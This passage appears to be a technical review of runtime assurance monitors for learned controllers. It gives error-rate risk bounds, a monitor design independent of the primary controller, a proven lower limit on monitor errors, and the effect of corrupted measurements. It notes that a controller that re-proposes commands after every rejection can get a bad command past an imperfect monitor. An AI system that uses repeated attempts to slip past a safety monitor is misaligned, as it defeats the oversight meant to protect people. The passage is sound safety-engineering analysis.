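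*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes an article by Kaczmarek (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) that treats the monitor itself as an imperfect sensor. Kaczmarek uses the monitor's measured rates of missed and false alarms, and its measured distribution of delays, to bound the risk of failure over a limited period. The risk grows with the length of the period because more dangerous situations arise. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous situations and detects another 0.4% too late. Over 100 dangerous situations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not if they share a cause, such as low sun.

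Error rates can also depend on the primary controller, a dependence that runtime assurance is supposed to avoid. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of bad commands. If the primary controller proposes another command after every rejection, as many learned planners do, and the monitor's errors are independent, a bad command has a 40% chance of getting through within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50.

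Wan and colleagues therefore have the monitor compute the whole set of acceptable commands without relying on the primary controller's proposals. At each check, the monitor has a set of states that probably includes the true one, and it accepts only commands that are safe from all of them. If these sets include the true state throughout the mission with a probability of at least 1 − Γ, and the assurances from the design stage fail with a probability of at most *η*, the total risk is at most

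Γ + *η*,

whatever the primary controller does. The value of Γ must apply to the whole mission. If engineers know only that the risk is at most one in 1,000 at each check, and the monitor checks ten times a second, the sum reaches 100% after 100 seconds and the bound is worthless. The sets must also cover all variables jointly. With 13 independent variables and a 95% range for each, all 13 true values lie within their ranges only 51% of the time.

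Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Consider two states that require different decisions. Let *α* be the probability of wrongly accepting a command in the dangerous state, *β* the probability of wrongly rejecting it in the harmless one, and *δ* a measure of how well the available readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

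In the scalar system with one step of delay, the primary controller may push outward at full strength at 0.35 but not at 0.36. If the sensor error is equally likely to be any value between −0.05 and 0.05, the readings from these two states overlap by 90%, so *δ* is 0.1. If a monitor uses a single reading and accepts the push at 0.36 in at most 1% of cases, it must reject the push at 0.35 in at least 89%. Better sensors reduce the number of needless handovers. Without them, the monitor can only restrict the controller to commands that are safe in both states, or hand over to the fallback if there are none.

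Deliberate corruption of the measurements has no error rate, and Al-Eryani proves that safety without needless handovers then depends on having enough trustworthy measurements.
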